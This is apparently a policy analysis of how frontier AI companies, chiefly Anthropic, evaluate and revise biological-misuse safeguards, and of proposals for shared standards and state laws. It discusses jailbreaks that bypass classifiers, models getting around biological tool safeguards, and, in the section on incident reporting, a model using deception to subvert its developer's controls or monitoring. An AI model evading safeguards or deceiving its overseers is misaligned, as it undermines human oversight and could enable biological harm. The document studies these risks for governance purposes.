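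OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" and applied its biological safeguards in July 2025, after two changes in the leadership of its preparedness work, so turnover does not show that safeguards became weaker. A written framework can preserve a procedure when staff change, but it is less able to preserve the judgement needed to interpret mixed results. Companies rely on that judgement more as they give up fixed tests.

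Internal review can also miss simple failures. The 11-month gap in classifier coverage of contractors' chats was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. According to Constantin, Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict in the later report that disclosed the gap. The company deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its experts, internal critics and executives all had a chance to examine the first report.

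METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a different fault in the February report. With access to non-public material, it assessed the section on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. In May 2026, METR said it expected Anthropic to amend the public version. The review did not cover biology, but the biological assessment goes through the same internal process.

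Anthropic has several checks on its executives. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm examines compliance about once a year. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review, and reviewers have needed its approval. SecureBio has assessed one recent Risk Report.

These checks have large gaps for biological risks. The annual examination covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A biological danger alone would not trigger that requirement, so the Trust would have to decide whether to ask for a review. In July 2026 the company also stopped promising the unredacted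 report to all staff with ordinary clearance, because it considered some of the information too sensitive for a growing workforce. This is reasonable for security, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. This would take few resources and would involve people who do not run the company day to day. But board members would still owe their positions to the company's own governance, so their approval would not amount to outside control.

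### Rules that the company can rewrite

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it need not give any earlier notice. Five revisions since 2024 have affected biology:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
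| 15 October 2024 | Drops tests fixed in advance; describes ASL-3 safeguards by the result they should achieve | Fixed tests may miss risks, and methods change quickly |
| 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 14 May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | The main danger is many users sharing a jailbreak, not theft by a few employees |
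| 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; turns stronger security into an industry recommendation; rewords the upper threshold | One company's restraint may not make the world safer |
| 26 May 2026 | Rewords the upper threshold again | To match the danger of concern more closely |

Until the May 2025 change, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company's reason for the change is plausible for the lower threshold, where a widely shared jailbreak could reach far more people than a stolen model. But Anthropic narrowed the standard about a week before it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet that standard, and no outsider had to agree that the narrower version was adequate.

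#### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That commitment implied that the company would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 removed that language on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic also had practical reasons for changing its policy, besides the collective-action argument and the old policy's incentive to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the ambiguous results of its biological tests made the thresholds hard to use as red lines that would persuade the public or other developers to act. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company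 also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post where he speaks for himself and not for Anthropic, that the promise was never as firm as people thought. He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

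The exceptions had grown over time. According to GovAI's history of the policy, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act in that case.

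In a GovAI analysis of the 2026 change, written in their own names, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged the company's reputation, and pausing would have shown the world that it took the danger seriously. A report that admits a high risk while defending the release will attract less attention. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken their own without adding anything in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which Williams and Freund compare to "grading its own homework".

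They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They think Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because the second would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally, and stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They conclude that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

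This defends Anthropic's honesty more than it defends company control. One reason Williams and Freund are not more worried about losing the commitment is that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If informed observers discounted the promise while it was in force, it offered the public little protection. thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to admit the change, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies and governments harder. In a companion post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because he expects Anthropic to do what it thinks best and sees little in the text that would stop it.

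Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since pushed harder. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), released in June, asks governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results.

#### The upper biological threshold

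Anthropic has worded its upper threshold in three different ways since March 2025. The two most recent wordings differ in the help that the model gives, the team that receives it and the harm that could follow:

| | From 24 February 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps attackers obtain and use a weapon | Replaces scarce experts whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
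| Example of a team | Moderately resourced and backed by experts | Well-resourced, with recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the May change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. But the same model could meet the threshold under one wording and not the other. The new wording requires a model to provide more help before it counts as dangerous, since a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. However, it lowers the amount of harm required.

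Two weeks after the change, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 against the new wording and found that the model did not meet the threshold. Its finding that the model could materially improve an expert team's chances sounds close to the "significant help" in the February version. Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed the older threshold, provided the weapons involved could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new definition may well describe the danger better, and the dates do not show that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model. Even so, a company can redefine a threshold shortly before an important test of it, as Anthropic did, and outsiders have to trust its reasons.

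The change seems to have made little difference to Anthropic's protections against misuse by users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In the chat applications, an older Opus model answered those queries instead. The safeguards therefore covered many more biological uses than before, which is roughly what Anthropic's plan calls for when a model has crossed the upper threshold.

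The judgement mattered more for security against theft. For any threshold that its models have crossed, Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether the company meets its own recommendation for the industry, which here is roughly RAND's Level 4. The Mythos 5 card acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were prioritising this. If it had declared the threshold crossed, it would have had to explain that weakness in light of its recommendation.

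Anthropic can also loosen the safeguards themselves. In August 2026 it made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company had said at launch that it chose broad classifiers to release the model sooner and would make them more precise later. Researchers benefit when fewer harmless requests are blocked. But the 85% figure alone does not show whether the model also blocks fewer dangerous requests, and no one outside Anthropic had to check this before the change took effect.

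### Success that depends on one company's choice

Even when a company makes a good decision, nothing ensures that the next company will do the same. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* bases this argument on two events in 2026, both concerning cyber rather than biological capabilities.

Claude Mythos, which preceded Mythos 5, could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access before any wider release so they could repair their systems. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. There was no established system for evaluating the model or organising the defence.

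The release of Fable 5 about two months later went worse. US officials feared that users would bypass its safeguards and gain access to its hacking abilities. They raised this in informal talks, and the Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. In response, Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, dates the suspension of both models to 12 June 2026 and attributes it to an export-control directive. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

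SecureBio expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experts knew fairly well which abilities to watch for, but biological danger is likely to increase gradually as models help with more of the work. It is also harder to judge from a model's answers how much danger the model adds, because a biological attack requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while a cyberattack can take effect as soon as the software runs. Early access might also achieve less, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than the few weeks in which a software company can often fix a weakness it has learned about.

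A defender of company control could read the same events differently, since Anthropic had a plan for Mythos and carried it out, and the government caused the confusion over Fable 5. Companies have also acted against biological misuse without being told to. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports, for example, that Anthropic banned accounts over the misuse cases it disclosed in September 2026.

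The Fable 5 episode is evidence against giving officials broad power without a clear procedure, but it does not make the companies' procedures more reliable. A developer with less cautious executives could have released Mythos to everyone at once, or Fable 5 with no special limits on biology. SecureBio wants independent evaluators to have real access to frontier models before a crisis, so that whoever has to decide already has evidence to rely on. SecureBio builds biological tests for AI models itself, so it has an interest in more testing. Its proposal leaves open who should have authority to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and what the developer would then have to do.

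## The case for a shared standard, and what it would contain

Two developers can both report that their models refuse dangerous biology requests, even if they tested them with different questions and defined "dangerous" differently. Outsiders can't tell from such reports which company has better safeguards. According to GovAI's June 2026 technical report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how they should strengthen as models become more capable.

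The companies also need a common measure to apply their own policies. OpenAI may lower its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's significantly better safeguard. Without agreed tests, each company decides for itself what counts as comparable or better.

Nobody has written a complete standard. Industry bodies, researchers and evaluators have written parts of one.

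### What the large developers agree on

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies and outside biosafety experts. The Forum found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain slight variations on the lower threshold, which is "significant" help to people with limited scientific expertise.

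This wording leaves room for large differences. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer has to use its own judgement. The baselines also differ. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open. It thinks a fixed year prevents the standard from slipping as everyone's tools improve, but may become too inflexible in the long run.

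Companies also differ on whom a model must be able to help before it reaches a threshold. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background in a relevant field, while Meta considers small groups of low or moderate skill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of the Abu Dhabi company G42, which refers to someone with "only introductory biology experience". G42 includes help with novel weapons in the same threshold, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI treat it separately.

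The Forum recommends that companies use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. It does not know which combination of evidence is enough. It points out that advice alone does not give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials, so it wants companies to use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards. Two companies could therefore agree that their models had crossed the threshold but respond quite differently.

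The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of July 2025 groups possible safeguards by what they do: limit a model's abilities, shape its behaviour, detect misuse, control access, or help others, such as DNA suppliers, to defend themselves. It also marks how established each one is. The experimental or proposed techniques still included verifying users' real identities and quietly slowing down or degrading answers to suspicious users.

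The Forum's taxonomy leaves out methods of protecting the safeguards themselves, such as preventing jailbreaks, so readers can't use it to tell a fragile classifier from a robust one. Forum members are not obliged to follow the taxonomy.

### Standards for reports and for evaluators

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. Most of them work at METR, SecureBio or GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and frontier AI companies.

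A developer that follows STREAM explains which threat each test concerns and which score, if any, would rule the dangerous ability in or out. It gives the number of questions, an example question with the model's answer, the grading method and, if people did the grading, how often they agreed. It identifies the exact version of the model and the techniques testers used to get the best performance from it. It reports scores with a measure of uncertainty and compares them with human performance, or explains why it makes no such comparison. The developer must also connect the results to its overall conclusion and state what evidence would have changed that conclusion. It discloses notable disagreements and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

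One important item is which safeguards were active during the test. A model that refuses most questions will get a low score, and readers may mistake its refusals for a lack of knowledge. Anyone who found a jailbreak would then have access to abilities that the report did not show. Other items would cover changes to a test. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the new score only if the company explains what it changed.

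STREAM is voluntary, and the experts who advised on it did not commit their employers to using it. But outsiders can use it without a developer's cooperation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist, which did not exist when they were written.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that they cover the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could disclose everything on the list about a poor test. The first version applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials with human participants. It concerns what a model can do, so it provides no way to report how well a classifier works.

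Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association to which SecureBio belongs, developed AEF-1 as a standard for evaluators. SecureBio has adopted it and published how it complies. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will use and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It accepts no funding that depends on its findings, and it controls its own methods and conclusions. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable results.

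These rules protect an evaluator's independence, but they do not oblige a developer to cooperate. If a company refuses to provide the version without safeguards, SecureBio can do little except report the refusal. The requirements SecureBio describes also do not set particular tests or pass marks. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessment as outsiders confirming a company's findings, checking them with independent methods or adding expertise. Its members use such assessments "where appropriate", which again leaves the decision with the company.

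Even an evaluator with good access to the model may see little of how the company runs it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations so far have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Evaluators can therefore miss gaps such as the one in Anthropic's contractor chats.

Governments have mostly worked on more general guidance. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed a first draft of a standard for testing all kinds of AI, but does not expect to prescribe particular methods because methods change too quickly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has written guidance for third-party evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, expects shared practices like these to make evaluations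 easier to compare. The network's stated purpose, measuring what advanced AI can do, covers only half of what a safeguard standard needs.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's report deals directly with the safeguards. It represents its authors' views and has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

It first recommends that developers report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk. Developers should also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. One candidate benchmark is BioTIER. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents it as a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer safe ones.

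A made-up example shows why developers need to report the shares of both dangerous and harmless requests they block. Suppose two developers each receive one million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Developer A blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 20% of the harmless ones. Developer B blocks 96% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
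|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that get through | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | about 200,000 | about 20,000 |
| Share of all requests handled correctly | 80% | 98% |
| Dangerous requests among those blocked | 1 in about 2,000 | 1 in about 200 |

A scores higher when only dangerous requests are counted, but a company that blocked every question about biology would get a perfect score on that measure. B handles a larger share of all requests correctly, but a company with no safeguards would beat them both with 99.99%, because dangerous requests are so rare.

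Any formula that combines the two rates has to include a judgement about how many wrongly blocked requests are as bad as one dangerous answer. A lets through three fewer dangerous requests than B but wrongly blocks about 180,000 more harmless ones, so it does better only if one dangerous answer causes more harm than about 60,000 wrongly blocked requests. Most people would probably accept that many blocked requests to stop an answer that gives decisive help with a pandemic weapon, but not to stop one that is only slightly more useful than a textbook. Results for each risk category therefore matter, because B's four misses might all be minor while A's single miss might be serious.

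A standard can avoid the formula by setting separate limits for dangerous and harmless requests. If developers had to block at least 95% of dangerous requests and no more than 5% of harmless ones, B would pass and A would fail. If the first limit rose to 98%, both would fail. Someone still has to choose the limits, but everyone can see them.

The figures also apply only if a person asks once and gives up. Attackers try again, and someone with a universal jailbreak may get nearly everything they ask for from either developer. GovAI's second recommendation is therefore a standard way to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. Performance matters because a jailbreak does less damage if the model contains little dangerous knowledge. FAR.AI tries to measure the difficulty of jailbreaking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by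 estimating what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably. Costs are easy to compare, but an estimate depends on the testers' skill and can become out of date as soon as someone finds a cheaper method.

In Recommendation 3, GovAI wants developers to report whether the safeguards are adequate for every major deployment configuration, or way of offering the same model. A model may have one set of safeguards in a public chat application, another on a cloud company's platform and a third for vetted scientists. A single result for the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would not describe the protection on either product.

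Recommendation 4 deals with the wide gap between the lower and upper biological thresholds. A model that almost reaches the upper threshold could be far more dangerous than one that has barely crossed the lower one, yet both belong to the same tier. GovAI asks developers to specify how their requirements strengthen within the tier as uplift increases. Anthropic's plan for that tier, for example, only requires the company to keep or improve its existing protections. A standard could require specific improvements when specific signs of greater uplift appear.

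New findings can also undermine safeguards on a model that has not changed. Under Recommendation 5, developers would report how they reassess and update their safeguards when this happens. Automated searches for jailbreaks, like Anthropic's, may make such findings frequent.

The last two recommendations are for legitimate researchers. GovAI wants developers to introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science (Recommendation 6). If Developer A's programme restored nine in ten of the harmless requests it had blocked, A would wrongly block about 20,000 requests, the same as B, while still letting through fewer dangerous ones. This only works if the vetting keeps attackers out, and a student without an institution might still have no access.

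Recommendation 7 is that developers add oversight to compensate whenever they relax a model's restrictions for trusted access. A company might, for example, keep closer records of what vetted users do or require their institution to supervise the work. Otherwise, a developer could get a strong result for the public version while offering a weakly protected version to anyone who obtained the right credentials.

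### Safeguard levels

GovAI thinks developers can act on these recommendations now, but does not regard them as a complete way to judge safeguards. Current evaluations largely examine protections applied to the model and miss other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore outlines the questions evaluators would have to answer about the whole set of safeguards. It also sketches how to combine the answers into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against particular kinds of attacker.

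The idea resembles RAND's scale for protecting model weights. One safeguard level might be enough against a lone novice, while a well-funded team might require a higher one. Such a scale would be more useful than a general score out of ten because a regulator or customer could compare the safeguard level with the danger the model poses.

Combining the results is difficult. If evaluators took an average, excellent refusal training could hide an almost complete lack of monitoring. If they used the lowest result, they would give no credit when one safeguard compensates for another, as closer oversight of vetted scientists is supposed to do. As a reasonable compromise, they could set a minimum for every essential safeguard and allow some compensation above it. They would also have to measure the rate of wrongly blocked requests separately, since a system can be very secure and almost useless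 to biologists. GovAI's levels are still a preliminary sketch, so nobody can yet certify that a product has reached one.

### What a full standard would need

A complete standard would need at least nine parts, and existing drafts cover them very unevenly:

| Part | Question it must answer | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which developers, models and biological dangers does it cover? | Partial draft: Frontier Model Forum briefs, mainly about language models |
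| Trigger | When do stronger safeguards become necessary? | Draft: the Forum's lower threshold, without an agreed baseline or meaning of "significant" |
| Tests | How do evaluators measure abilities and safeguards? | Drafts: STREAM for reports, AEF-1 for evaluators, BioTIER for refusals |
| Minimum performance | What result is good enough? | Early draft from FAR.AI; no agreed figures |
| Deployment configurations | Which versions of a product need their own assessment? | Recommendation only |
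| Trusted access | Who may have fewer restrictions, and after what checks? | Draft for specialised biological tools; recommendations for chatbots |
| Monitoring | How quickly and reliably must a company find misuse? | No draft; GovAI has outlined questions for evaluators |
| Incident sharing | Who must learn of a failure, and how soon? | No procedure common to all developers |
| Reassessment | What requires a new evaluation? | Recommendation only |

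The standard's scope is harder to define now that chatbots can operate biological design tools and, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned, may get around those tools' safeguards. A standard that covered only a chatbot's written answers would miss this. Evaluators could instead test the model with the tools customers can connect to it, although they could never try every combination.

For minimum performance, FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. This is a sensible starting point, because a company can hardly claim that a protection is impossible when its competitors have it. But the best current practice may not be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated companies' written policies and found that one combining all the leading practices would score 51%, almost three times the median.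 These ratings are only indirect evidence, because they cover policies and not how well classifiers work, but they suggest that a weak company could improve greatly by copying its peers and still not be safe.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) provides a model for trusted access. It sorts tools by level of risk and sets the checks on a user according to that level and the kind of access requested. A similar rule for chatbots might require less evidence from someone who wants detailed answers about virology than from someone who wants most of the classifiers switched off. Common checks would also make it harder for someone rejected by one company to find a more lenient one, and could spare genuine researchers from proving their identity differently to each developer.

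A monitoring standard would need a result that evaluators can measure. Evaluators could set up harmless accounts that imitate suspicious behaviour, then record how many the company finds and how long it takes. They would need the company's cooperation and probably access to its internal systems, which few evaluators have had. Counting banned accounts would not work as a measure, since a high number could mean good detection or a lot of misuse.

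Incident sharing is one of the least developed parts of a shared standard. When a researcher finds a jailbreak in one company's model, other companies may need to know, because the same method might work on theirs. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes several obstacles to sharing this information. Companies have inconsistent channels for reports, and confidentiality agreements can prevent researchers from publishing what they found. The company judges how serious the problem is and has an incentive to play it down. Researchers may also break a company's terms of use just by looking for harmful answers, and legal protections for people who report security flaws often exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper writes from his own experience trying to report jailbreaks, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both would benefit from better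 rules.

A standard could address much of this by naming a confidential recipient for reports, setting a deadline for the developer's response and protecting researchers who follow the procedure. The recipient could then warn other developers without publishing the method. Sharing information about suspicious users would be more difficult, since one company's mistake could lock an innocent biologist out of every major model. That part of the standard would need privacy rules and a way to appeal.

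### Competition law, attackers and shared flaws

A voluntary standard is partly an agreement between competitors, and competition law limits what competitors may agree on. Companies that jointly delayed products or refused the same customers would take a considerable legal risk. Large developers could also write requirements so expensive that smaller rivals could not meet them. A published test that any developer can take poses much less of a problem, especially if an independent body writes it and each company still makes its own decisions about releases and prices. These concerns are a good reason to keep commercial plans out of the discussions and to get legal advice about incident sharing, but a weak reason to have no common test.

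Detailed biological questions carry the greatest risk of informing attackers, who might learn from a public test which steps experts consider most important. Developers could also train their models on the questions and score well without improving their safeguards.

Evaluators already have ways to reduce these risks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts reporting into tiers. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen may have learned the answers. SecureBio also reports only summary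 results to developers, forbids them to train on its evaluations, and puts marker text in its tests to help detect leaks.

Keeping the questions secret means fewer people can check whether they are any good. Readers have to trust the evaluator, which makes AEF-1's rules on funding and independence more important. A standard could publish the categories of danger, the scoring method and the required results while keeping the questions private. It could also require a second evaluator to examine the private material from time to time.

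The objection about a shared flaw is more serious. If every developer had to use the same classifier, a single jailbreak might defeat all of them at once, whereas an attacker now has to find a weakness in each company's system. Different safeguards therefore have some value even when one is slightly worse than the others.

The usual reply is that a standard can specify the test and the required result while letting each company choose its method. It might require that evaluators with a given budget and amount of time fail to find a universal jailbreak, whether the developer uses classifiers or another method. This would preserve most of the flexibility Anthropic wants. Companies also already copy one another's safeguards, so the absence of a standard does not guarantee variety.

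But even if developers use different safeguards, a shared test can leave out an important kind of biological help, which every developer may then neglect and still pass. Evaluators can make this less likely by changing the private questions, using more than one testing organisation and giving some experts time to search for problems that no fixed test covers. A standard would also have to require reassessment when evaluators find a gap, including for products that have already passed.

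For some safeguards, nobody can yet measure the result well enough for this approach. A standard may then have to prescribe a few procedures, such as running classifiers on all traffic unless the developer has recorded and justified an exception. Companies could still use different classifiers, and an auditor could check compliance against their internal records.

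## The case for making the standard law

A voluntary standard binds only the developers that accept it, and only for as long as they accept it. They are most likely to abandon it when it puts them at a disadvantage, for instance when a finished model needs months more work on its safeguards and a rival is about to release its own. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed anyone's permission when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and OpenAI added an exception to its framework for cases where competitors are careless.

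AI companies already jointly promised, in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, to publish the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that every frontier company adopted the commitments, but that the resulting thresholds differ in scope, precision and even the kinds of risk they cover. It cites a count by METR in which only nine of twelve published policies contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

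If outsiders cannot compare companies' thresholds, a company can choose a weak one and still claim to have kept the same promise as its rivals. Those rivals then come under pressure to weaken theirs. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, measured in a shared way, that any company could exceed. Outsiders could use it immediately to compare companies, but no one could enforce it until there was an oversight body with the power to audit developers and impose consequences.

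A legislature can create such a body and bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary scheme. A statute also eases the competition-law problem, because developers can each comply with it without making an agreement with their rivals.

### Three powers a binding standard needs

Someone outside the company must have the power to decide that a model has crossed a biological threshold. When Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the upper threshold, no official could have overruled it. Without this power, a law can require strong safeguards for dangerous models and still let each developer declare that it has no dangerous models.

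The authority must also be able to test the model with its safeguards switched off and examine the company's internal records. Nobody could have discovered the gap in Anthropic's coverage of contractors' chats by reading the company's published policy.

Finally, the authority needs to be able to impose a penalty that costs a company more than it would save by breaking the rule. None of these powers requires officials to choose a particular classifier or training method.

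The instruments that existed or had passed by late 2026 supply these powers very unevenly:

| Instrument | Who decides that a model is dangerous | Who can inspect | Maximum penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | No routine inspection | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | No inspection, but a state office receives reports and can require more | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
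| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with its main duties from 2028 | The developer | A private auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | A designated verification organisation, if the developer hires one | None |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Sets rules for auditors, not a duty to be audited | None |
| EU AI Act, with the safety chapter of its Code of Practice | The developer at first, but the European Commission can demand action | The Commission or experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
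| US executive order on model testing (2026) | Nobody with power over the developer | Testers, if the developer agrees | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The developer | An outside auditor, under a voluntary promise | None |

### What the state laws say about biological weapons

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of "catastrophic risk". California's SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One way a model could do so is by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

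The companies' lower threshold depends on whether the model can help people with basic technical training. The statutory standard depends on the quality of the help, but the statutes contain no test for when help reaches expert level. Each developer therefore has to set its own thresholds for expert-level help, and two developers can set different ones without breaking the law.

The statutes are stricter than some company policies on one point. They exclude information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, lets the company consider a rival's unsafe release when setting its own requirements.

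The duty to report incidents is much weaker. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, and must report harm from a catastrophic risk once the harm has happened. It would not have to report a universal jailbreak that unlocked detailed help with a pathogen until the jailbreak had led to harm, unless the model had also used deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Nor would Anthropic have had to report the gap in its contractor chats. These are the failures that other developers and officials would most want to know about early.

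All three laws also apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most biological design tools are specialised, so the laws probably do not cover them, even though an AI agent may be able to operate them for a user with no expertise.

### Holding companies to their own frameworks

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased weights. The law does not specify what any threshold or safeguard should be.

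*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a large company could write in its framework that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. The statute supports this reading, since a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new framework with its reasons, and nobody has to find those reasons adequate. According to ARI, the state also has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

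Legislators weakened SB 53 with amendments that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, took assessments of internal use out of the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that SB 53 had replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

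New York went the same way. The legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act did set a minimum of sorts by prohibiting developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. A text published by the New York State Senate would also have let the attorney general see a company's unredacted safety protocol on request. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite, which she signed in March 2026.

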